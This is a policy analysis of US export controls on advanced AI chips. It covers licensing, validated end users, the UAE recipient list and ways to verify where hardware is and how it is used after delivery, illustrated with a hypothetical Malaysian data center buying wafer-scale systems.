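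BIS normally answers comments when it issues a later version of a rule, so for now readers have to infer its answer from the rules themselves. Neither rule requires the seller to audit the buyer's customers. The January rule lets the exporter verify the facts "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", meaning the buyer. Under the November rule, the seller's duty depends on what it knows, and the data center, which has the contracts and billing records, has a separate duty of due diligence.

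A seller can reasonably rely on a cloud company to identify its large, direct customers. At the rental price implied by Heim and Egan's 2023 estimate, about $5 per H100 per hour, 758 chips would cost about $33 million a year. The cloud company's managers will know who is paying them that much and can tell the seller. If they don't want to reveal the name, an independent auditor could check the customer list and report only whether Chinese use stays below the limit. This works less well for many small customers or a chain of resellers, because the cloud company may not know who the users are.

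The 12,000,000 TPP limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers" combined. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without a rule like this, an operator could put 50 wafers in each of three buildings and stay below the limit at every one.

But most cloud companies connect their sites to some extent, and a seller can't tell from the outside how closely the sites work together. Going by Morrison Foerster's description, a site that only stores another site's backups shouldn't count, because the two don't share work, but two sites that pass users' requests back and forth probably do. The firm considers the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for industry to comment on. It also suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves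 Chinese customers from the rest. This would also help sellers, because the operator could show them a much clearer record.

A third difficulty is that the seller may receive only a signed certificate. The alleged Super Micro scheme used false end-user documents, and a buyer willing to lie about where the servers are going would presumably lie about who will log in to them. Lying about remote users is also easier than lying about location, because an engineer visiting the site sees the same machines whoever is using them.

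Under the January rule, BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of what exporters certify. In November it said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and might respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements or lowering their status in the export-control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could be placed on the Entity List or temporarily lose access to American exports.

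Those threats give an established cloud company a good reason to be honest, since it will want more chips, but they matter less to a front company that plans to place one order and disappear. A seller can strengthen the certificate by making it part of the contract. For example, it could require Meranti to report its largest customers and their parent companies every quarter, let an auditor compare the report with billing records, and accept a suspension of support if it refuses. If the vendor operates the installation, it could compare the report with its own usage records.

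### The legal dispute and the bill in Congress

Data center operators also have a legal complaint, because they served Chinese companies for years while BIS's published position was that remote access fell outside the EAR. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of such earlier arrangements.

The government argues that a Chinese company that can't buy a chip without a licence shouldn't get the same benefit by renting it. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release that uses the administration's name for AI, BIS says the rule brings protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. The government's argument is a good reason to change the policy, but it doesn't show that earlier rentals were illegal, and operators had two BIS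 opinions to rely on.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to a machine directly, rather than only through the machine's export or transfer. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. To become law, a bill also needs the Senate's approval and normally the president's signature.

In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as "an important step." The bill would still go further. The rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents machines in a US data center if those machines have never been exported. It also has a high threshold, and contains only a threat of future restrictions on services that began before it. The bill would let BIS require the cloud company to get a licence for the customer, whether or not the machines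 had ever been exported. The seller would then mainly have to confirm that the cloud company had the licences it needed.

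## Getting the sale authorized: licences, validated end users and named recipients

The seller needs a licence to ship the 48 systems even if Meranti answers every question well, showing that its founders control the company, the hall in Johor is ready, and its customers are all Malaysian. Sellers have needed a licence for deliveries to Malaysia since November 19, 2026.

Under American rules, the government has backed a seller's decision with its own in three ways. BIS can license the sale, or it can approve the buyer's data center in advance, which makes the buyer a validated end user. It can also name the buyer on a list of organizations that may receive advanced chips without a licence, as it did for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in July 2026.

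### A licence for each sale

In a licence application, the seller describes the machines, their quantity and value, and what the buyer will use them for. The seller also names the purchaser, any company that will handle the goods on the way, the end user and the "ultimate consignee", the party that finally receives the goods. Most of this comes from the file the seller built while checking the buyer.

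BIS shares applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under the EAR, the agencies have 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president, not counting certain delays, such as the time officials spend checking the buyer abroad.

This review helps mainly because officials may know things the seller can't find out. If sellers had needed a licence for Singapore while Commerce was investigating Megaspeed, any application that named the company would have gone to an agency that already suspected it. The review would have helped less with the orders that Megaspeed allegedly placed through other companies, because officials start from the same documents as the seller and could be misled by the same false end-user certificate.

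For some sales to China and Macau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires much more than this. To get the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026, an exporter must certify several things unrelated to the buyer. It must show that the sale won't delay any order from an American customer, and that making the chips won't use factory capacity that American customers need. The total computing power of the product shipped to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what customers in the United States have received for use there.

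This last condition is hard on young companies. A vendor that has shipped 10,000 chips to American customers could send up to 5,000 to China, but one whose first big customers were in Europe or the Gulf could send almost none, however carefully it screened the Chinese buyer.

BIS can, at any time and for any reason, disqualify the laboratory that tests an exporter's chips. The exporter then loses access to the easier review until it finds another laboratory. Nvidia can probably find a replacement quickly, but a vendor with an unusual design may first have to teach the new laboratory how to run its chips.

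The January rule also treats Chinese companies differently depending on where they want the chips. BIS reviews applications to send a qualifying chip to a company in Shanghai case by case, but still presumes it will refuse if the same company wants the chip at its office in Singapore.

### Five countries and an exception for American buyers

The November 2026 licence requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in its press release, so pressure to add a country may come from outside the bureau.

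Sellers don't need this licence for chips going to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they have to report these shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security has published separate reporting instructions and warns that they may change. Morrison Foerster also notes a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way when the rule took effect.

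Cerebras, for example, needs a licence to sell 48 systems to Meranti. If Amazon wanted to install the same systems in the hall next door, under the exception Cerebras would only have to file the report, as long as the hall didn't give Chinese companies enough computing power to trigger section 744.24.

It makes sense to treat the two buyers differently, because American courts can easily reach Amazon's managers and records, and Amazon has far more to lose than Meranti if it breaks the rules. But the exception depends on where a company has its headquarters, and American companies aren't always trustworthy. Prosecutors say that Janford Realtor in Florida and ALX Solutions in California both helped send chips to China. A similar company could set up a data center in Malaysia and claim the exception. The report would at least give BIS a name and a destination to check.

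The exception also gives small vendors a reason to sell to large American cloud companies instead of local ones. This probably helps with screening, since rental is easier to control than a sale. But the extra paperwork makes Malaysian and Brazilian companies that want to run their own machines less attractive customers.

### Approving a data center in advance

BIS started the validated end user program in 2007 for civilian buyers in China and soon extended it to India. Once BIS approved a buyer, American exporters could send it certain goods without applying for a licence each time.

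In October 2024, BIS opened its validated end user program to data centers (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, Federal Register, 2024). Data centers could apply if they were in a country outside Country Group D:5 where sellers needed a licence for the most powerful chips. The UAE was one of these eligible countries at the time.

An applicant had to provide:

- a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it from sharing one
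- an account of any dealings with companies on US government blacklists
- its physical security arrangements, and its rules on which employees could enter the data center or log in to the machines
- its cybersecurity plan, including how it would monitor activity and report incidents
- an estimate of how much computing power each use would need
- a description of its network and service providers
- a plan for keeping banned technology and vendors out of its supply chain
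- its export-control training and compliance procedures

Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would then review the company's compliance record and its relationships with American and foreign firms. They would also consider whether the host government had promised that the data center would use the technology safely and securely. The applicant had to get its own government to contact Washington about this, so a well-run company's application could fail if its government was slow or uninterested.

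BIS would set conditions to suit the risk. For example, it might require the data center to keep out anyone working for a company on the Entity List, or limit how much computing power it could provide to countries of concern. The data center also had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials, who would check for missing chips and misuse of its computing power.

Every six months, the data center would report which chips it had, when they arrived and who received them. It would also explain how it was using its computing power and list its current customers. It couldn't move the chips to another site in the same country unless BIS had approved that site for the same company.

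A cloud company that won't show its customer list to a chip seller has less reason to withhold it from the US government. Officials can also compare successive reports, while a seller may see only one list.

The seller has much less to do under the validated end user program. Before the first shipment, it gets a certificate from the data center about the end use and compliance with the program, and keeps records. One approval can also serve several suppliers, while under ordinary licensing each supplier has to apply separately to sell to the same buyer. But BIS's approval letter specifies which items the data center may receive, so a vendor of wafer-scale systems should check that the letter covers its machines as well as GPUs.

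### The expansion that BIS never enforced

BIS doesn't appear to have announced any approval of a data center under the October 2024 version, so it's hard to know how well it would have worked. The Biden administration replaced it after just over three months.

The AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, split validated end users into two types. Companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could apply for a "universal" approval covering data centers in many countries. Other companies could apply for a "national" approval for a single country, which limited how much computing power they could buy.

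According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025), exporters didn't have to comply with the rule until May 15, 2025, and some of the basic security requirements for validated end users wouldn't apply until January 2026. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Industry and several American allies had objected to it, according to Morrison Foerster.

The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded it in November 2026. BIS kept a few parts, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls over certain foreign-made chips. BIS doesn't explain in its summary of the November rule whether data centers can again apply under the 2024 system. If they can, a Malaysian cloud company that expects to buy chips every year has reason to consider applying. Otherwise,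 each of its suppliers will need a licence.

### What happened to the Korean chip plants

BIS can withdraw its approval, as it did under the original program with Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies that make memory chips at large factories in China. Until then, those factories were validated end users and could receive American chipmaking equipment without individual licences.

BIS announced in August 2025 that it would end this arrangement on December 31. It wanted to treat the factories the same as competitors that already needed licences. The United States then gave the two companies annual licences for 2026. BIS had removed other companies from the program in December 2024, when it published *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

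So BIS can withdraw validated status, even from large companies from an allied country. That's useful if it discovers that a buyer has misled it. But BIS can also withdraw the status because policy has changed, and a data center that has spent heavily on meeting the requirements may then have to go back to ordinary licences. Companies will be less willing to spend that money if they think the next administration could take the status away.

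### The UAE's named recipients

BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, a group of countries that get favorable treatment, on July 10, 2026. The rule appears in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. BIS cited the UAE's military cooperation with the United States, its investments there and its own export control system.

The move would normally have freed the whole country from the licence requirement. BIS kept the requirement, but made an exception for three kinds of recipient:

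| Recipient | What it may receive without a licence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Advanced chips and many other sensitive goods | Excludes state-owned corporations, and contractors and grantees of government agencies |
| G42 and Core42 | Advanced chips | Ends on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Advanced chips and many other sensitive goods | Includes their subsidiaries |

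The other sensitive goods include thermal cameras, which help guard data centers. BIS also plans to look favorably on licence applications for chips and servers involving MGX, another UAE company. Sellers still need a licence to supply MGX but can expect to get one.

Other organizations can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to tell the applicant. This is probably much faster than the process for a validated data center, which needs its own government's help before it can get an answer. The Defense and Energy Departments, which would help review a data center, have no formal role in this decision.

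The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers each applicant's compliance record and ability to follow the rules. Its published list of recipients, in *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), doesn't require them to hand over customer lists, file regular reports or accept on-site reviews. It also gives no addresses for G42 and Core42, so their approval isn't limited to particular buildings. The United States and the UAE may have agreed on such safeguards elsewhere, perhaps in their May 2025 deal on AI, but a seller can't confirm that from the list.

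*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the law firm Skadden, advises exporters to confirm that the ultimate consignee and every end user are on the list, since it isn't enough for the purchaser to be listed. Approval doesn't override the controls on particular end users and end uses, so a seller that knows G42 will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies may still need a licence.

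### Cerebras and its two customers in Abu Dhabi

Cerebras's relationship with G42 has gone through several kinds of government review, the first of which concerned ownership. In September 2024 Cerebras disclosed that it had notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that checks foreign investments for security risks. G42 provided more than 80% of Cerebras's revenue and planned to buy more than 22 million of its shares.

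Cerebras later argued that it had changed the arrangement enough to make a review unnecessary. On March 31, 2025, it said it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). That removed one obstacle to going public, although Cerebras didn't list on Nasdaq until May 2026.

Cerebras needed export licences to send machines to Abu Dhabi, and the investment review didn't provide them. But ownership and licensing are connected, because a customer that owns a large part of its supplier may be able to influence how carefully the supplier checks it. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say a board member helped get orders past the compliance staff. A major shareholder could apply similar pressure without breaking any law.

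While these reviews were going on, the university MBZUAI overtook G42 as Cerebras's biggest customer. BIS put G42 on the UAE list, so it can now receive Cerebras systems without a licence, but did not list MBZUAI. G42 accounted for only about 28% of Cerebras's 2025 revenue from the two. That revenue includes services and may include machines that never left the United States, so the share doesn't measure exports.

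Accounting rules class MBZUAI and G42 as related parties, but that doesn't seem to be enough for MBZUAI to qualify without being named. BIS listed Core42 separately from G42 and specifically mentioned another company, G42 Cloud Technology. It would hardly have needed to do that if approval automatically covered everyone connected with G42.

MBZUAI could also argue that it's a government agency. The list doesn't define "government agency", but it excludes state-owned corporations and organizations that receive government grants. A university that depends on public money could easily fall into the second group. Unless BIS confirms that MBZUAI counts as an agency, Cerebras should assume that it needs a licence for each export to the university. Cerebras already has at least one licence, so the July rule doesn't stop these sales, though it doesn't make them easier.

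Cerebras can't avoid the problem by delivering MBZUAI's machines to G42, because every end user has to be on the list. It's less clear whether the university would count as an end user if G42 owned the machines and the university only used them over the internet. BIS used to treat remote computing as outside the export rules, and the UAE list doesn't address this, so a careful seller would ask BIS before shipping.

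The simplest solution would be for MBZUAI to apply to join the list. If the Secretary of Commerce kept to the 30-day limit, the university would have an answer in little more than a month.

BIS expects G42 and Core42 to become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply for approval again. The Skadden memo gives the deadline as April 10, but the rule and the published list both give April 6. BIS doesn't explain in the rule what the companies would have to do to become American. According to the list, their approval ends on the deadline unless BIS issues a notice, so moving G42's headquarters may not be enough.

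A contract that Cerebras signs with G42 now could easily include deliveries after April 6. The contract should make those deliveries conditional on a new approval or licence. Otherwise Cerebras could be legally required to deliver machines it isn't allowed to export.

Amazon and OpenAI, two other large Cerebras customers, are both on the list. If OpenAI installed some of its Cerebras systems in the UAE, Cerebras wouldn't normally need a licence. Egan and colleagues add that companies on the list will have to make fewer mandatory filings with CFIUS when they invest in American businesses. Joining the list could therefore make it easier for a UAE customer to buy shares in its supplier as well as the supplier's systems.

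### Which method works best for a small vendor?

The table compares the three methods on the points that matter most to sellers and the government. The middle column describes the October 2024 version of the validated end user program.

| | Licence | Validated data center | UAE list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A 90-day limit with exceptions; the seller applies again for new sales | Probably slow at first; no licence needed for later shipments | 30 days for a decision; no licence needed for later shipments |
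| Depth of vetting | Four departments review the sale, largely using the seller's information | Four departments review the buyer's security, customers and use of computing power, with regular reports and on-site reviews | Commerce reviews the buyer's record and compliance, after consulting two senior officials |
| Power to revoke | BIS can add conditions or refuse the next licence | BIS can withdraw the status | BIS can remove a name or let an approval expire |
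| Burden on a small vendor | Heavy, and repeated for new sales | Light; most of the work falls on the buyer | Very light; the vendor checks the list and the end users |

BIS estimates that applying for a licence takes exporters very little time or money. It expected the UAE rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, saving exporters 25 hours and $950 in total, or half an hour and $19 per application. As with BIS's estimate for the China applications, that can cover little more than filling in the form.

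The wait is often the bigger burden for a small vendor. Cerebras got nearly two thirds of its revenue from MBZUAI in the first quarter of 2026. If a licence for a customer that size arrives three months late, much of a quarter's revenue can be late too. Nvidia has many more customers and can send the chips to someone else in the meantime, but a vendor that has built a large cluster for one buyer may have to store it.

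A small vendor also has fewer people to handle applications. Cerebras spent $11.0 million that quarter on general and administrative costs, which normally include lawyers, accountants and senior managers. With that budget it can prepare a few large applications well, but a company selling hundreds of smaller systems in Southeast Asia would find it much harder to do the same work for each sale.

For a first sale to a new company, a licence still seems the best choice. Meranti has six employees and no track record, so it would struggle to produce everything BIS wanted from a validated data center, and it hasn't yet done anything to earn a place on a list. A licence lets officials review this one order and require the seller to deliver straight to the finished hall.

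The case for validated status is stronger for repeat customers. MBZUAI and G42 have bought a great deal from Cerebras, and investigating their owners again before every shipment would probably reveal little new. Regular reports on who is using the machines would be much more useful. The buyer would do most of the work, which is reasonable because it has the information.

The UAE list is the easiest method for sellers, but it gives them the least reason for confidence. If a listed company later diverts its chips, the seller can show that BIS had approved the company, but not that anyone had looked at its customers or visited its data center. BIS could fix much of this by adding the 2024 program's reporting and inspection requirements to the list.

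The expiry date on G42's approval is worth copying. When an approval expires, the company has to show that it still deserves one. Without an end date, officials have to find a reason to withdraw the approval, and the company will probably fight the decision. Two or three years would give a data center operator time to plan its purchases. G42 got less than nine months, which is short for a company buying large AI systems.

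Withdrawing an approval stops the buyer from getting more machines, but doesn't recover the ones it already has. It may also affect repairs, because a replacement system sent from California is an export too. The threat is more serious for a buyer of wafer-scale systems, who usually can't get a replacement from anyone except the original vendor, than for a buyer with a large stock of GPUs.

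## Checking the machine after delivery

Suppose BIS licenses Meranti's order, and in June the seller's engineers install all 48 systems in the finished hall in Johor. The seller has a list of serial numbers and a signed contract but no longer owns the machines. To find out a year later whether they are still there and who is using them, somebody has to visit the hall, get data from the machines or trust Meranti's answer.

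### How an end-use check works

The US government makes some of these visits itself. In an end-use check, officials visit a foreign company to confirm that it is genuine, or that it still has an exported item and is using it as agreed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Export control officers, who work from American embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks.

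The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports that might reach Russia and Belarus, describes how BIS checks goods after delivery. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes a check. After a supervisor approves it, BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges a date. An officer then goes to the site, looks for the goods, asks how the company uses them and collects evidence.

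After the check, the officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the company is following the rules. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion, and BIS should open an investigative lead and put the company on an internal watch list. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused access or had no office at its address. BIS should put these companies on the watch list too, and may add them to its public Unverified List.

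BIS sends pairs of agents from the United States to countries that have no officer nearby. They typically complete 25 to 30 checks in a week, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). The subcommittee found that BIS could visit such countries only every two to three years. At five or six visits a day, agents can confirm that a company exists and that a machine is on the floor, but they can hardly work out who is logging in to an AI cluster.

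Advance notice also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, as the Super Micro group allegedly did with its replica servers. In Johor, the officer should choose a few of the 48 systems on the spot and ask Meranti to run a program on them. Few officers will have seen a wafer-scale system, so bringing one of the vendor's engineers would help.

### How many checks end badly

BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 (Axios, 2025). If they did 88% of that year's checks, each did about 135, or two to three a week. By July 2026, BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted money for 65, according to the bureau head's prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026).

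About a quarter of checks end with an unfavorable or unverified rating, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2023 Annual Report* reports that 25% of that year's 1,509 checks led to follow-up such as a licence denial or an investigation.

Most of these cases may not involve proven misuse. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 38 unfavorable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). BIS picks shipments that already look risky, so these shares are probably much lower for exports as a whole. None of these figures covers AI hardware separately.

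BIS doesn't always complete its checks or act promptly on bad results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. It found 99 still open in BIS's system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Another 13 checks had unsatisfactory results, but staff hadn't put the Chinese companies on the watch list. BIS added them or opened leads after the auditors raised the problem. The Russia audit found that BIS took 706 days to add one company to the list.

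The auditors also criticized BIS for checking less than 1% of exports. BIS replied that most American exports are outside its authority, and that many others, such as farm goods, need no security inspection. BIS is right that the percentage is a poor measure, especially for AI hardware. The goods covered by the 23 missed checks were worth $1.75 million in total, far less than a large accelerator cluster. A single officer could probably visit every foreign site with a wafer-scale system each year.

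Access for inspections depends on the host government. China used to delay visits, so in October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would put companies on the Unverified List, and then on the Entity List, if their government kept blocking checks. BIS says the policy cleared its backlog of checks in China, but the threat matters less to a buyer that needs no more American goods.

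### The supercomputer safeguard plans

The United States once demanded much more from foreign buyers of supercomputers, which could help them design nuclear weapons or break codes. From the 1980s, the buyer and the vendor had to agree to a security safeguard plan before the government would license a sale. The EAR later set out a standard list of conditions, from which officials could choose:

- The buyer could use the machine only for approved purposes, and couldn't move it or pass it on without permission.
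- Security staff supervised the machine around the clock. They could inspect any program and stop one that broke the licence conditions.
- The staff checked the usage logs every day and kept them for at least a year.
- They decided who could use the machine, and guarded against unauthorized access from remote terminals.
- The vendor kept representatives on site or within easy reach. They attended when staff opened accounts, assigned passwords or approved new programs.

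India's purchase of a Cray X-MP is the best-known example. India wanted a powerful model for a science institute in Bangalore, but American officials feared that it would help India's nuclear program. In 1987 they approved a smaller model for weather forecasting in New Delhi, with strict limits on its use and Cray staff at the site. India accepted, but in 1988 it set up a state center to build its own supercomputers. The center produced its first, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

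There is little public evidence on how well the plans prevented misuse. The best-known violations of the 1990s involved ordinary commercial machines sold without such supervision. After the United States relaxed its rules in 1996, computers from Silicon Graphics and IBM reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without the required licences. A Sun Microsystems computer sold through a Hong Kong dealer ended up at a military institute in Changsha, and China returned it in 1997.

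The plans probably helped prevent diversion, since a buyer could hardly ship a Cray abroad while Cray's engineers were working on it. Stopping misuse inside the building was harder. Forecasting weather and modeling nuclear explosions both require simulating moving fluids, so a guard had to understand a program to know whether to stop it.

The plans became impractical when clusters of ordinary processors matched the performance of supercomputers, because vendors could not station engineers with every server they sold. In 1997 Congress ordered checks on powerful computers exported to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. BIS still reports on this duty, but it made no such checks in fiscal 2023 because it had issued no licences for the computers concerned.

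Wafer-scale systems resemble the old Cray supercomputers more than ordinary servers, because there are few of them and the vendor's engineers already work on them. Keeping one person on site around the clock takes about five full-time employees, a modest cost for a cluster worth tens of millions of dollars, though it would make no sense for a customer with a single system.

### What the vendor can write into the sale

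The simplest contract term forbids the buyer to resell or move the machine without the vendor's consent, but it binds only the buyer. In 2017 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case about Lexmark printer cartridges, that a company can't use its patents to control a product after selling it. If Meranti breaks its promise, the vendor can sue Meranti, but it usually has no contract with the new owner. If Meranti was a front company, suing it may achieve nothing.

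The contract can also give the vendor a right to inspect. It should allow visits at short notice, let the inspector choose which systems to test, and require Meranti to report, by serial number, any system that is repaired or moved. BIS can make the same terms a condition of the export licence, so that violating them is also illegal.

However, BIS has sometimes removed conditions from licences. Defense Department officials told GAO, the congressional audit office, that BIS had done this to seven licences after the agencies had agreed on the conditions. BIS said it had done so to five, because the conditions repeated the exporter's promises or didn't apply to the sale.

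Software gives the vendor more control. A wafer can't run a new model until the vendor's compiler has translated the model into instructions. The vendor normally licenses the compiler instead of selling it, so the vendor can refuse a licence to an owner it hasn't approved. The licence should run for a fixed term, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2012 that buyers may resell software they have paid to use indefinitely.

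A buyer that is refused the compiler can still run any model it has already compiled. The refusal would soon affect a company that trains new models, but one that runs a single finished model could continue until customers wanted something better. The vendor can get faster results by designing the machine to stop when its software licence expires. The vendor might renew the licence every 90 days, as long as Meranti has sent its customer report and allowed any inspection that was due.

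Withholding spare parts works more slowly, because the owner of 48 systems can take some apart to repair the others.

Not all specialized vendors have this leverage. Tenstorrent publishes much of its software for anyone to use, so it can't withhold that software from a buyer. A company that sells inference cards through server companies may not know which customer has them. Renewable licences would help in that case, because the final owner would have to contact the card maker no matter who sold the server.

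Machines can also send the vendor usage data, such as the number of active systems, their hours of operation and the dates on which the owner loaded new models. From this data the vendor could tell, without seeing prompts or answers, whether Meranti's cluster was as busy as its customer reports implied, but not who the customers were.

Many sensitive sites don't allow machines to contact anyone outside. The table shows which controls could still work there.

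| Control | What it can do | At a site cut off from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on resale or relocation | Lets the vendor sue the original buyer | Works |
| Inspection | Confirms that the machines are present and running | Works if the buyer admits the inspector |
| Service and spare parts | Shows the vendor where some machines are; refusal wears down the cluster over time | Works if the buyer admits the engineer |
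| Expiring software licence | Stops new models or all use, depending on the design | Works if someone carries in a renewal file |
| Usage data | Shows how much the owner uses the machines | Works only if someone carries out the logs |
| Location check over the network | Shows roughly where a machine is | Fails |

A disconnected machine also needs a reliable way to measure time, or the owner could set its clock back and keep using an expired licence. A counter inside the machine that allows 2,160 hours of operation (90 days of continuous use) would prevent this. The logs need a digital signature that the owner can't forge. Even then, the vendor would learn about a missing machine only when the next file or visit was due.

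### Confirming where a machine is

A location check can use a signal's travel time. A trusted server in Singapore sends the machine a random number. The machine signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 5 milliseconds, the machine must be less than 500 kilometers away. A reply from Hainan, China's nearest province at about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 20 milliseconds.

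The owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the key is near the server. A slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The key has to be inside the chip or firmly attached to it. In a wafer-scale installation, an ordinary host computer handles outside communication. If the key were in that computer, Meranti could leave the computer in Johor to reply to the server while the wafers went to China.

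In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that can help customers see where their GPUs are. The company had also developed a way to estimate a chip's location from communication delays. The software is weaker than a compulsory check because a smuggler can choose not to install it.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of check on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this account. Since the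 company has already built much of the technology, the argument that tracking can't work looks weak, at least for its newer GPUs.

In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense act, whose final text was due in December (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported products. This could be a location signal, but regular inspections of the buyer's site would also qualify.

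Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections. A buyer who knows the date can hide the evidence, so inspectors should come at random or with little notice. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. Both criticisms seem fair, though Commerce could act before the deadlines and write stricter inspection rules itself.

Makers of specialized accelerators would benefit from having a choice of methods. Nvidia has so many chips in so many places that software is the only practical way to track them. A wafer-scale vendor could begin with inspections while it develops a secure key for its next machine. A small maker of inference cards would have more trouble, because it has a smaller engineering budget than Nvidia and more sites to visit than a wafer-scale vendor.

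No location check would reveal remote use by a company in Shanghai. The vendor would need usage data and customer records for that.

### What buyers object to

Buyers have good reasons to dislike sending usage data to a vendor, since it can reveal when a company is about to release a model or whether its business is shrinking. Cerebras rents out its own machines, so a cloud company that buys its systems would be reporting to a competitor. The data could go to an independent auditor instead, as customer lists could. Many buyers could accept that, but an intelligence agency probably couldn't, since even a record of its busy hours may be secret.

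Foreign governments also object to American supervision on their territory. A British university or a hospital in Abu Dhabi might ask why it needs an American company's permission to move its own computer to another building. Sellers can reply that the buyer accepted this condition in return for the machine, but India accepted similar conditions and then worked to escape them. Inspectors from the buyer's own government would be easier to accept, though Washington would have to trust them to report violations by a company from their own country.

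Buyers worry most about remote shutdown. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors and argued that hackers would exploit a built-in kill switch. That is a serious objection to any system in which one stolen password could turn off thousands of machines.

The risk that a vendor could turn off a customer's machine is a weaker argument against location checks, which don't require that power. An expiring licence does give the vendor that power, even if it takes 90 days to work. A young chip company might also fail, leaving nobody to renew its customers' licences. A fair contract would let existing models keep running during a dispute, require an independent arbitrator to approve a full shutdown, and leave a copy of the renewal system with a third party in case the vendor closes.

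A hospital or power company could still reasonably refuse to depend on a machine that might stop. For these buyers, inspections and a ban on resale are probably the most a vendor can ask.

### When Meranti goes bankrupt

Suppose Meranti is honest but loses its largest customer in its second year. It borrowed from a bank in Singapore to buy the 48 systems and pledged them as security. When it misses its payments, the bank appoints a receiver to take control of the machines and sell them.

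The receiver has a list of serial numbers and an estimate of what the systems are worth. Meranti made its promises about resale, inspections and customer reports in a contract that the bank didn't sign. Meranti's staff, who knew about these promises, have left. The vendor may hear about the bankruptcy only when its invoices go unpaid.

The receiver sells 30 systems to a data center in Penang and 18 to an equipment dealer. The export licence covers Meranti as the end user, so the receiver and the new owners need to find out whether BIS must authorize each transfer. A receiver who mainly sells office buildings and trucks may not know to check this.

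The company in Penang soon asks the vendor for the compiler and a service contract. The vendor can then check the company's owners and customers, and refuse to help until any required licence is in place. The record has a gap of a few months, which the vendor can fill.

The dealer never calls, and it sells its 18 systems to a buyer who wants to run models Meranti had already compiled. Those 18 systems have as much computing power as 230 to 270 H100s, based on the dense speeds estimated for Cerebras's current wafer. BIS's shipping records still list all 48 systems at Meranti's address. If an officer visits a year later and finds an empty hall, BIS can rate the check "unverified" and add Meranti to its watch list, but the company no longer exists.

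A location signal would be of limited help here. The vendor would notice when the 18 machines stopped replying, but couldn't tell whether they had been moved, because a bankrupt company may also have turned off the power or stopped paying for its internet connection. To find out, the vendor would have to send someone to look before the receiver finished selling the equipment.

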